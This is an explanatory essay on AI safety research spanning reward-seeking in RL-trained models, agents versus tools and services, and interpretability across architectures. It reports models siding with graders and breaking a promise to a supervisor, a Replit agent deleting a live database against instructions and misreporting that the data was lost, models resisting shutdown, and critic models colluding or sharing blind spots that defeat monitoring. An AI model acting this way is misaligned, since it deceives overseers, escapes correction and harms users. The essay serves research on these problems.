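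*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the boat to separate two ideas that people often confuse. Reward hacking is any unintended behaviour that earns a high reward. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it, which the boat could not have done because it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly if it expects the grader to catch it cheating, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model whose goal is to do the job properly.

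Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models side with graders or users by changing what the models believed about their graders. They took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another would learn the reverse. If both copies write in whichever style they think the grader likes, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise a test and answer accordingly.

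On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. RL had therefore changed how the model responded to graders in particular, not just how readily it learned from the documents.

A more worrying test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise in 87 per cent of runs after it learned from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise in 9 per cent after it learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. An early version broke it in 40 and 24 per cent of runs respectively. The late version's rate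 was also about 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

The increase was clear on short programming problems and in the promise test, but weaker and less certain on two other sets of tasks. It may also depend on the model. During a training course, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This may be because Olmo 3 went through less RL than o3, but nobody has confirmed it.

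### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain how a habit can spread during RL. Each attempt at a task has an advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the average for the group of attempts at that task, measured in standard deviations. In each batch, a behaviour gains strength in proportion to

share of attempts that show it × its average advantage.

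A rare habit can therefore spread as fast as a common one if it pays much better.

Suppose a model uses a programming trick in 10 per cent of its attempts at the only kind of task where the trick works. It also reasons about what the grader will reward in 1 per cent of its attempts at every kind of task, and both habits bring the same advantage when they appear. If the model trains only on the kind of task where the trick works, the trick gains strength ten times as fast as reasoning about the grader. If the developer spreads the same number of attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick appears in only 0.1 per cent of all attempts, and reasoning about the grader gains strength ten times as fast as the trick.

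*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for these pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis using an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough.

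This prediction is uncomfortable because varied training was the usual remedy for a model that learns the wrong lesson from narrow examples. But sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works on almost every task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, so accurate graders should matter at least as much as the mix of tasks. Developers could also penalise a model for writing about its grader, but the model might then keep seeking reward without writing about the grader.

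### What each line needed from the system

Whether a method carried over from earlier RL agents to LLMs depended largely on what it required. Learning from comparisons requires outputs that people can rank, which both game-playing agents and LLMs produce. An impact measure requires a description of the environment, an action that counts as doing nothing, and a way to estimate what else the agent could achieve. A gridworld has all three, but a conversation has none of them in a usable form. Reward hacking, which is a hazard rather than a method, can occur wherever training optimizes strongly for an imperfect score, so it became prominent again when developers used more RL.

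Commercial incentives also played a part. RLHF made products that people liked, while an impact penalty mainly makes an agent more hesitant, which is hard to sell. LLMs also removed part of the original need for impact penalties. Researchers in 2016 wanted a robot to avoid breaking a vase even if nobody had told it that vases matter, and an LLM has already learned from its training text that people care about them.

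Safe exploration is a useful test of these explanations because it requires little. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach a target without entering unsafe areas. The usual approach is to maximise reward while keeping a separate count of harmful events below a limit. An LLM trained by RL also learns from trial and error, and developers could count its harmful actions in the same way. If a method's requirements alone determined whether research on it revived, this work should have returned along with RL.

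Research on safe exploration has had much less influence than RLHF, probably because the danger it addresses has shrunk. Developers usually train LLM agents on disposable copies of computer systems, where deleting a database does no harm, and the models have already learned from text that a wet mop shouldn't touch an electrical socket. For a safety method to stay useful when the form of AI changes, the hazard it addresses must also persist. Safe exploration could become important again if agents keep learning after release, on systems that people depend on.

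The hazard of side effects, by contrast, has clearly returned with agents that can change real files and accounts. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Researchers have begun to reuse the old tests for such systems. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) runs five of the gridworlds with agents that have to discover the dangers from experience, and adds versions set in office work, such as moving a database. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the grids to LLMs as text without telling them the goal, the reward or what counts as safe.

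Impact measures should be easier to apply to these agents than to chatbots or even robots. A computer's files are a well-defined state, and an operator can copy the disk, let the agent work on one copy, and list every difference between the two. That comparison doesn't cover emails or payments that have already gone out. It also runs into the spinning fan problem again, because a harmless log may change thousands of times, while one altered line in a permissions file may expose a whole company. An LLM could probably read the list and tell which changes matter, but the safeguard would then depend on an LLM's judgement, which the original measures were designed not to need.

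## AI as tools and services instead of agents

MIRI's theorists studied the danger from a system that pursues its own goals, so some critics asked why anyone would need to build one. Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that advanced AI could be a tool that only gives advice, and Eric Drexler suggested in 2019 that it could be a large collection of services. Either design would reduce the risk only if developers found it about as useful as an agent.

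### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, partly because its researchers seemed to take for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute.

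Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. An agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would score highest, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to a person along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky thought they could leave out the action. A tool that needed more data would recommend collecting it.

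He considered this much safer than trying to perfect an agent's goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the argument that an all-powerful agent was friendly, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore a theory of safe agents too, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

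The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents in the market, because having a person approve each step slows the work down. Suppose a task takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to check the work. If AI does the other nine hours' work a hundred times faster, the task takes about 1.1 hours with the check and less than six minutes without it. As the AI gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time.

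The person may also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, including misclicks, and they now do little except prepare openings.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does and refrain from acting when action doesn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think. But Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to process. Every transformer makes this choice without affecting anything outside the computation. The choice is useful, but it doesn't require goals in the world. LLMs later got most of their knowledge by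 predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no outside action.

Training models to predict text also turned out to lead to agents. In a later revision, Gwern wrote that the risk of dangerous planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 learned to imitate agents from text alone. A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the most effective resources available, and that the AI itself is one of them.

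Gwern's economic argument has held up best. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that AI companies try to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Coding products that display a command and wait for approval still keep Karnofsky's steps separate, but many of them let users turn off the approval requirement.

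### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that people would want AI systems that act, but objected to putting every ability into one system. He divided the work of a self-contained machine among specialised parts, as he had done with assemblers, and called the result Comprehensive AI Services.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another service. Drexler defined general intelligence as the ability to develop new services. If someone needed a system to inspect bridges, for example, one service might clarify the request, others would design and train the system, and others would criticise and test it. Together, these services could meet any demand, although none would have every ability.

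If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing networks, building benchmarks and tuning the training process. Developers can automate these one at a time, which would speed up progress, possibly a great deal, without any system rewriting itself. Earlier writers had expected a self-improving agent to drive such an acceleration. Drexler thought such an agent would be one possible product of automated research, and would offer "no compelling value" because services could already do anything useful it might do.

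This structure allows several safety measures. One is to separate learning from use, so that each released version is a fixed piece of software that developers can test. Copies in use send back data, which a development service uses to train the next version. Drexler pointed out that a system can be intelligent without learning during use, just as we would still call an expert intelligent if a drug stopped them from forming new memories.

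Services can also have bounded tasks. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually found this worrying, since it means a brilliant system may have terrible goals. Drexler used it to reassure, because a brilliant system may equally have the goal of translating one document cheaply by noon, and gathering power would only delay the translation. A translation system may need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives, but it applies that knowledge to turning one text into another.

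Drexler proposed that, for questions where people can't easily judge the answer, several AI systems should propose answers and others should look for faults. Critics expected the systems to collude. Drexler replied that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. A designer can instead use many different systems, give each only the information it needs, and start each one afresh for every question. Any one of the systems looking for faults could then expose a deception.

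He did not claim the result would be safe. Services could help criminals, create addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. He thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it. He also saw no sharp line between a safe service and an unsafe agent.

### One model for many tasks

Drexler's main mistake was to expect that AI services would continue to run on specialised networks. In 2019, the network that recognised faces was different from one that translated French or played Go. He found it "difficult to imagine" what generality in a single system could mean across the whole of human knowledge. A month later, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a single language model that could attempt several tasks without being trained separately for each.

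His own report described a Google network that had learned to translate twelve language pairs with no more weights than a network for one pair, and did nearly as well as the best single-pair networks. He took this as evidence that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. It was also an early sign that one network could do the work of many without needing more weights.

A forum post written more than four years after the report explains why this matters so much. In its hypothetical example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. In billions of dollars, automating n tasks costs 1,000n with separate models and 999 + n with a shared one.

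| Tasks automated | Separate models | Shared model | Shared model, average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000bn | $1,000bn | $1,000bn |
| 2 | $2,000bn | $1,001bn | $500.5bn |
| 10 | $10,000bn | $1,009bn | $100.9bn |
| 100 | $100,000bn | $1,099bn | $11.0bn |
| 1,000 | $1,000,000bn | $1,999bn | $2.0bn |

Suppose the industry spends $500 billion a year. If it builds a separate model for each task, it automates one task every two years, starting with the most valuable. If it builds a shared model and adapts it to each task, it automates nothing for two years and then 500 tasks a year. A task worth $5 billion would never justify its own model, but it easily justifies an adaptation. Automation that is gradual in Drexler's picture therefore happens quickly once the shared model is built.

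The invented numbers exaggerate how sudden the transition is, because real models became general gradually. The post's guess is that a model able to automate almost everything would take 100,000 to 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely able to automate a few valuable tasks. The lower figure would still mean a fast transition.

High fixed costs also favour a few large firms. In the example, a company that has already trained its model can sell an adaptation for little more than $1 billion, while a newcomer with a hundred customers has to charge each of them about $11 billion to break even. The post predicted that only a few companies would supply the leading models, and this is roughly what happened, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hard with one another. The example also assumes that whoever pays for the model keeps it private. When a developer publishes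 its model's weights, other companies can adapt the model without paying the fixed cost.

Sharing a model changes the pattern of failures too. If a thousand separately trained services each have a 1 per cent chance of some serious flaw, about ten will have it. If all thousand are adaptations of one model with a 1 per cent chance of the flaw, and adaptation doesn't remove it, most likely none has it, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The expected number is ten in both cases, but an economy can cope with ten faulty services much more easily than with a thousand that fail together. Sharing a model also has advantages, because its developer can correct the flaw in one place and a regulator has only a few companies to watch. The post suggests that these advantages and disadvantages might roughly cancel out, which seems optimistic for a flaw that nobody notices until the model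 is in use everywhere.

Specialisation doesn't disappear, because large general models are expensive to run. A company that only needs translation has good reason to use a smaller version adapted to that task. But a system that does a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible.

### Drexler's reviews of his own forecast

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He admitted that LLMs were very far from anything he had expected, but judged that his abstract model still fit how people were developing and using AI.

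Some of his sections had held up well. LLMs confirm that a system can learn an enormous amount before it takes any action, and that it can act without continuing to learn. He had suggested training models on news, fiction and law to predict what people would approve of, and LLMs now make such predictions. Developers were also using LLMs to write training data and grade other models' answers, so AI was helping to improve AI without any system modifying itself.

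Other sections had proved less accurate. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single LLM could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He responded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a narrow job with a little training or a written instruction. He had also argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, because its makers would have to fit every ability into one system. Training on text had since produced many of those abilities in a single model, and he conceded that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively.

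Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that general agents were worth more than services, but he now thought developers could build them more directly than he had supposed, and probably would. He was also less reassured by his argument that intelligent systems needn't seek power, because a model that can play almost any character can play a power-seeking agent, even when its task gives it no reason to.

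The abstract model survived partly because very little could contradict it. Drexler used "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence, and he counted building and running agents among the services. By that definition, a general agent that does a company's accounts is another service. Drexler's testable claims were that the parts would be specialised and that general agents would add little, and neither has held up well.

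In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler claims that compound systems, which combine several components, have become dominant, and that coordinating them has become central to AI development. He supports this with a February 2024 quotation from Berkeley AI Research, which made the weaker claim that compound systems "increasingly" produce the best results. Even if compound systems are dominant, that doesn't show that AI is taking the form of services instead of agents, because a general model connected to a search engine and a program that checks code is a compound system even if the model makes every decision.

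### Agents that do a day's work

A better test of the services model is how much one general system can do alone. METR introduced a measure of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and let AI models attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve in which a model's chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, not how long the model runs.

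*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that AI models' time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, more than a working day. That estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research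 are also getting harder to measure.

Work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of the horizon at 80 per cent success with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam thinks extrapolating from METR's chart greatly overstates how long a task AI can handle in real research.

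Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Drexler's expectation that people would keep the strategic decisions and delegate the execution, although he based it on what people would prefer, not on AI being bad at strategy.

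Drexler's forecast about research has done very well. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, this is the acceleration Drexler described, in which AI speeds up research without a single agent rewriting itself, although general models do much of the work he had assigned to specialised tools.

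Teams of agents look more like his design. An orchestrator, usually a general model, divides a job into parts, gives each part to another agent, checks the results and decides what to do next. On paper this is a set of services with a coordinator. But the workers are often copies of the orchestrator with different instructions, so any of them could have done any of the jobs. And if the orchestrator pursues one goal for days and directs everyone else towards it, the team as a whole behaves much like a single agent. (In patchwork AGI, by contrast, general ability comes only from the group.)

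### Which safety measures survive

Of the safety measures proposed for AI services, separating learning from use has carried over best to agents. Developers still train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. An agent can keep notes that change its later behaviour, but people can read or delete them. The measure will fail if developers start continuously updating a model's weights while it is in use.

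Bounded tasks protect people less than Drexler hoped. A general model used as a translator can still write a computer virus, which a network trained only to translate cannot do, and a hostile document may contain instructions that lead it to write one. Its limits therefore have to come from its instructions and permissions instead of its abilities. An operator can still restrict an agent's time, budget and access to files, much as Android confines its programs, and these restrictions work whatever model the agent uses. But an agent that does a whole day's work needs wide permissions and makes many decisions that nobody specified.

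A bounded goal doesn't remove the incentive to resist shutdown either. Palisade Research gave models only a short series of maths problems to finish, and several still resisted shutdown. Drexler is right that a system with a bounded goal has no reason to preserve itself after its task ends. That limits the damage, but not by much if the task lasts for days or an operator immediately assigns another.

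Competing proposers and critics lose the most when the critics share blind spots. Suppose five critics each catch half of all deceptive proposals. If their errors are independent, all five miss about 3 per cent of deceptive proposals (1 in 32). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they all miss the same half, and the extra four add nothing. In an intermediate case, where one deceptive proposal in five exploits a weakness that all the copies share, adding more copies cannot reduce the miss rate below 20 per cent.

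Drexler had listed similarity among the conditions that help AI systems collude, and called diversity essential to independent checks. In 2023 he argued that developers can make copies of an LLM differ through further training and different instructions, and can withhold memory and communication. This should help against deliberate collusion, which requires the copies to coordinate. It is less likely to help against blind spots from the original training, since an instruction to be critical doesn't supply missing knowledge. Models from different companies make better critics, although the companies train them on much of the same text. Withholding memory is also harder for an agent on a long task than for a system that answers single questions, because the agent has to remember what it has done.

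### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler intended the services model as both a description of where AI was going and advice on how to build it. He thought it fortunate that the two matched, because developers more readily adopt safety measures that fit what they are already doing. If general agents really had offered no extra value, developers would have lost nothing by building services instead.

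Drexler's forecast has held up less well than his advice. Developers can still divide a job among agents with narrow permissions, have another company's model check the work, and leave the important choices to people. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* recommends much the same arrangement, modelled on how large organisations plan, approve and review their projects. None of this requires specialised networks. But shared models have made it cheaper to use one system for everything, so a developer who wants independent critics now has to pay for diversity that Drexler expected the market to supply.

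## Interpretability methods when the network architecture changes

Interpretability researchers look inside a network, so their work depends heavily on its architecture, whereas Drexler's competing critics would judge an AI system by its answers. Interpretability has already been through one change of architecture. In 2020 its best-known project studied networks that classify images, and by the end of 2021 the project's lead author was publishing on transformers that predict text.

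### Features and circuits in image networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that people can understand a neural network by studying its neurons and the weights between them. A neuron holds a single number, its activation, which the network computes from activations in the layer before. The researchers, then at OpenAI, took most of their examples from an image classifier called InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they described as speculative:

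- A network consists of features, meaningful properties of the input that correspond to single neurons or to combinations of neurons.
- Weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network whose computation people can follow.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called this universality.

Their most thorough example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. When the researchers adjusted an image to make one of these neurons as active as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron's activation faded as the next one's rose. Each neuron also had positive weights to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, arranged along the shape of the curve. The researchers then set the weights by hand to detect curves, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

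Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections. The researchers found a possible explanation in a neuron that detected cars from wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still distinguish the two features.

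Curve detectors appeared in four well-known image networks, but Olah and colleagues called this evidence for universality anecdotal. If universality turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

### What transformers required

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic began again with much simpler models. They studied transformers with at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and removed the ordinary neurons so that only attention heads remained.

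Image networks like InceptionV1 have nothing like an attention head. A head's output at token i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij × W_O W_V x_j.

Here x_j is the list of numbers the network holds for token j, A_ij is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to token j, and the matrix W_O W_V determines what the head copies. Researchers can therefore study where a head gets its information separately from what it does with that information.

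This separation explained some odd mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". At "in" or "at" it attends to the earlier "keep", and what it copies from there depends only on "keep". So it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

The heads that continue repeated sequences appear only in models with at least two layers. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, and treat each word as one token. A head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. At the second "Mr", a head in the next layer attends to "Dursley", the token recorded as following "Mr", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Elhage and colleagues called these second-layer heads induction heads. These heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they weren't relying on familiar phrases.

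The ordinary neurons were a much bigger problem. They account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and the researchers had made little progress with them. The older method of examining one number at a time also failed in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Rotating the axes of that total, and adjusting the weights to match, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a single coordinate has no special meaning.

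### Did Olah's team start again?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that Chris Olah's team had started over "from roughly square zero" on transformers, apart from some skills that are hard to identify. He expected the same to happen the next time the architecture changed, and advised looking for principles general enough to still apply. A reader replied that the team had progressed quickly on transformers, probably because much had carried over, including the idea of circuits and the principle of universality.

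They were partly talking about different things. A change of architecture may break a field's tools without undermining its ideas, and a tool may still work even if the particular findings made with it no longer hold.

Wentworth was right about the findings, since a catalogue of curve and dog detectors explains nothing about a model that reads text. He was also largely right about the tools. Researchers can adjust an image's pixels gradually to excite a neuron, but they can't gradually turn one word into another. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models.

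The reply was right about ideas, since the 2021 paper still looked for small, understandable algorithms in the weights and found one. Of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, only Olah also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the approach had passed to a mostly new group of people. But universality had carried over only as a hypothesis, because nobody had yet shown that networks this different learn similar features.

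Superposition became the most useful idea, although in 2020 it had mainly explained an obstacle. In February 2023, Olah wrote in a note added to the 2021 paper that its biggest weakness was the lack of progress on ordinary neurons, and that superposition was the suspected cause. By then, other researchers had also found that typical neurons in language models respond to unrelated things.

Anthropic's researchers first hoped to train models in which each neuron had only one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a single neuron that is either on or off to explain why this failed. The text has four equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model predicts correctly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average penalty, by the logarithmic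 rule used in pre-training, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The example doesn't depend on attention heads, so any network that learns by predicting tokens is likely to have neurons with mixed meanings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

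The researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small secondary networks that separate a model's features after the model has been trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes three steps: collect activations from one place in the model, train the autoencoder on them, and interpret the features it finds.

Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with one layer of 512 ordinary neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Let x be the list of 512 activations at some token. The autoencoder first computes a strength for every feature,

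f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features,

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) × d_i,

where each direction d_i is a list of 512 numbers with a total length of 1. Training adjusts the matrix W_e, the directions and the constants b_d and b_e to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i(x).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets its price.

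Suppose a model has only two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4, and the constants are zero. The autoencoder has three features: French with direction (1, 0), legal language with (0, 1) and recipes with (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, it could rebuild the activations in several ways.

| Features used | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| French at 3, legal language at 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
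| Recipes at 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Recipes at 4.95 | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

The activations of two neurons aren't enough to determine the strengths of three features, but the penalty favours the solution that uses only one feature. It also makes the autoencoder's estimate of that feature's strength slightly too low, at 4.95 instead of 5. A later version, called Top-K, limits the number of features directly by keeping only the strongest few at each token.

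The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and studied one set of 4,096 features most closely. To interpret a feature, they looked at the text that activated it most and at how it affected the model's predictions. The autoencoder's formulas take only a list of activations as input, from any network, which is a good reason to expect the method to transfer to other architectures.

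### Tests on recurrent networks

By 2024, researchers could test whether interpretability methods transfer to new language models that don't use attention. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) such as Mamba and RWKV instead compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, which they update at each token.

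In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods developed on transformers on RNNs. The first was steering. They averaged a model's activations when it chose answers showing some behaviour, subtracted the average for the opposite answers, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, an RNN, and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering had little effect on some behaviours, including flattery. The researchers had expected RNNs to be easier to steer because of their compressed state, but the effects were somewhat smaller than in transformers.

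The second method, the tuned lens, translates the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. The lens depends on each layer adding to a running total, and the layers in both RNNs also do this.

The third test is closest to a safety problem. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever a question mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations, on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, and used them to recover the right answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one simple probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the matching transformer across eleven tasks. Another averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. On two arithmetic tasks, the probes did no better than chance on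 either model.

All three methods worked with little or no change, but they extract useful signals from a network without explaining its computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, went further by comparing features and circuits. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Mamba and of Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely. A correlation of 1 means the two features rise and fall together exactly.

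| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from new autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features of a Pythia model trained from another random start | 0.76 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did, but individual neurons hardly matched at all. The result is much stronger evidence for universality than the image networks provided, and it depends on a tool that didn't exist in 2020.

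However, the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers think a pair of complex features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. This seems plausible, but it means the evidence is weakest for features like deception or a hidden goal, which would matter most for safety.

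*Towards Universality* also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads. The researchers replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from an altered text and watched how the prediction changed. They found that Mamba uses much the same algorithm as transformers. One component merges information about neighbouring tokens and writes it into the state, and the model retrieves it at a later token. Mamba writes the information one token late, and the researchers don't know why. They had to find the components from scratch, but they knew from the transformer work what algorithm to look for.

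In a more recent comparison, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) used 10 million tokens and a smaller Pythia model. Nagaraj found no systematic difference between the features of the two architectures, but calls this preliminary support for universality.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats, whereas an ordinary LLM writes one token after another. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Top-K autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary LLMs for comparison.

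Researchers had to make two changes to use autoencoders on a diffusion language model. In an ordinary LLM, every activation comes from visible text, but in a diffusion model an activation may come from a blank, so they trained separate autoencoders for blanks and visible tokens. They also had to steer the model at each of 30 rounds of prediction instead of in a single pass.

With these changes the method worked, in some respects better than on ordinary LLMs. The steering score measured how much steering strengthened the intended concept, adjusted for how fluent the text remained. In the deepest layer tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen, the matching LLM. In one middle layer Qwen did slightly better, scoring 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. Some of Dream's advantage may come from having 30 chances to push the text in the right direction.

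*DLM-Scope* also tested whether an autoencoder still works after further training of the same model. The researchers trained one set of autoencoders on the original Dream and another on a version tuned to follow instructions, then used both on the tuned version. The two sets performed almost identically in five of the six layers. In the deepest layer, the set trained on the original Dream damaged the model's predictions much more. A safety team that reuses an old autoencoder could therefore miss changes that tuning made to the model.

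These results count against Wentworth's forecast that the next change would force interpretability research to start over, but both changes were smaller than the one he had in mind. Mamba and the diffusion models still process text as tokens and pass a running total between layers, and the diffusion models still use attention. The models tested were also all far smaller than the leading ones.

### Would it work on any capable network?

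Some alignment researchers expect sparse decomposition to work on almost any capable AI, including one that isn't an LLM. A general system needs a huge amount of knowledge, but only a little of it matters for any one task. A question about tax law doesn't require facts about volcanoes, for example. Most of the system's components should therefore be inactive at any moment, and researchers can study the few that are active. The argument doesn't require superposition, or that the system write out its reasoning, as some other kinds of monitoring do.

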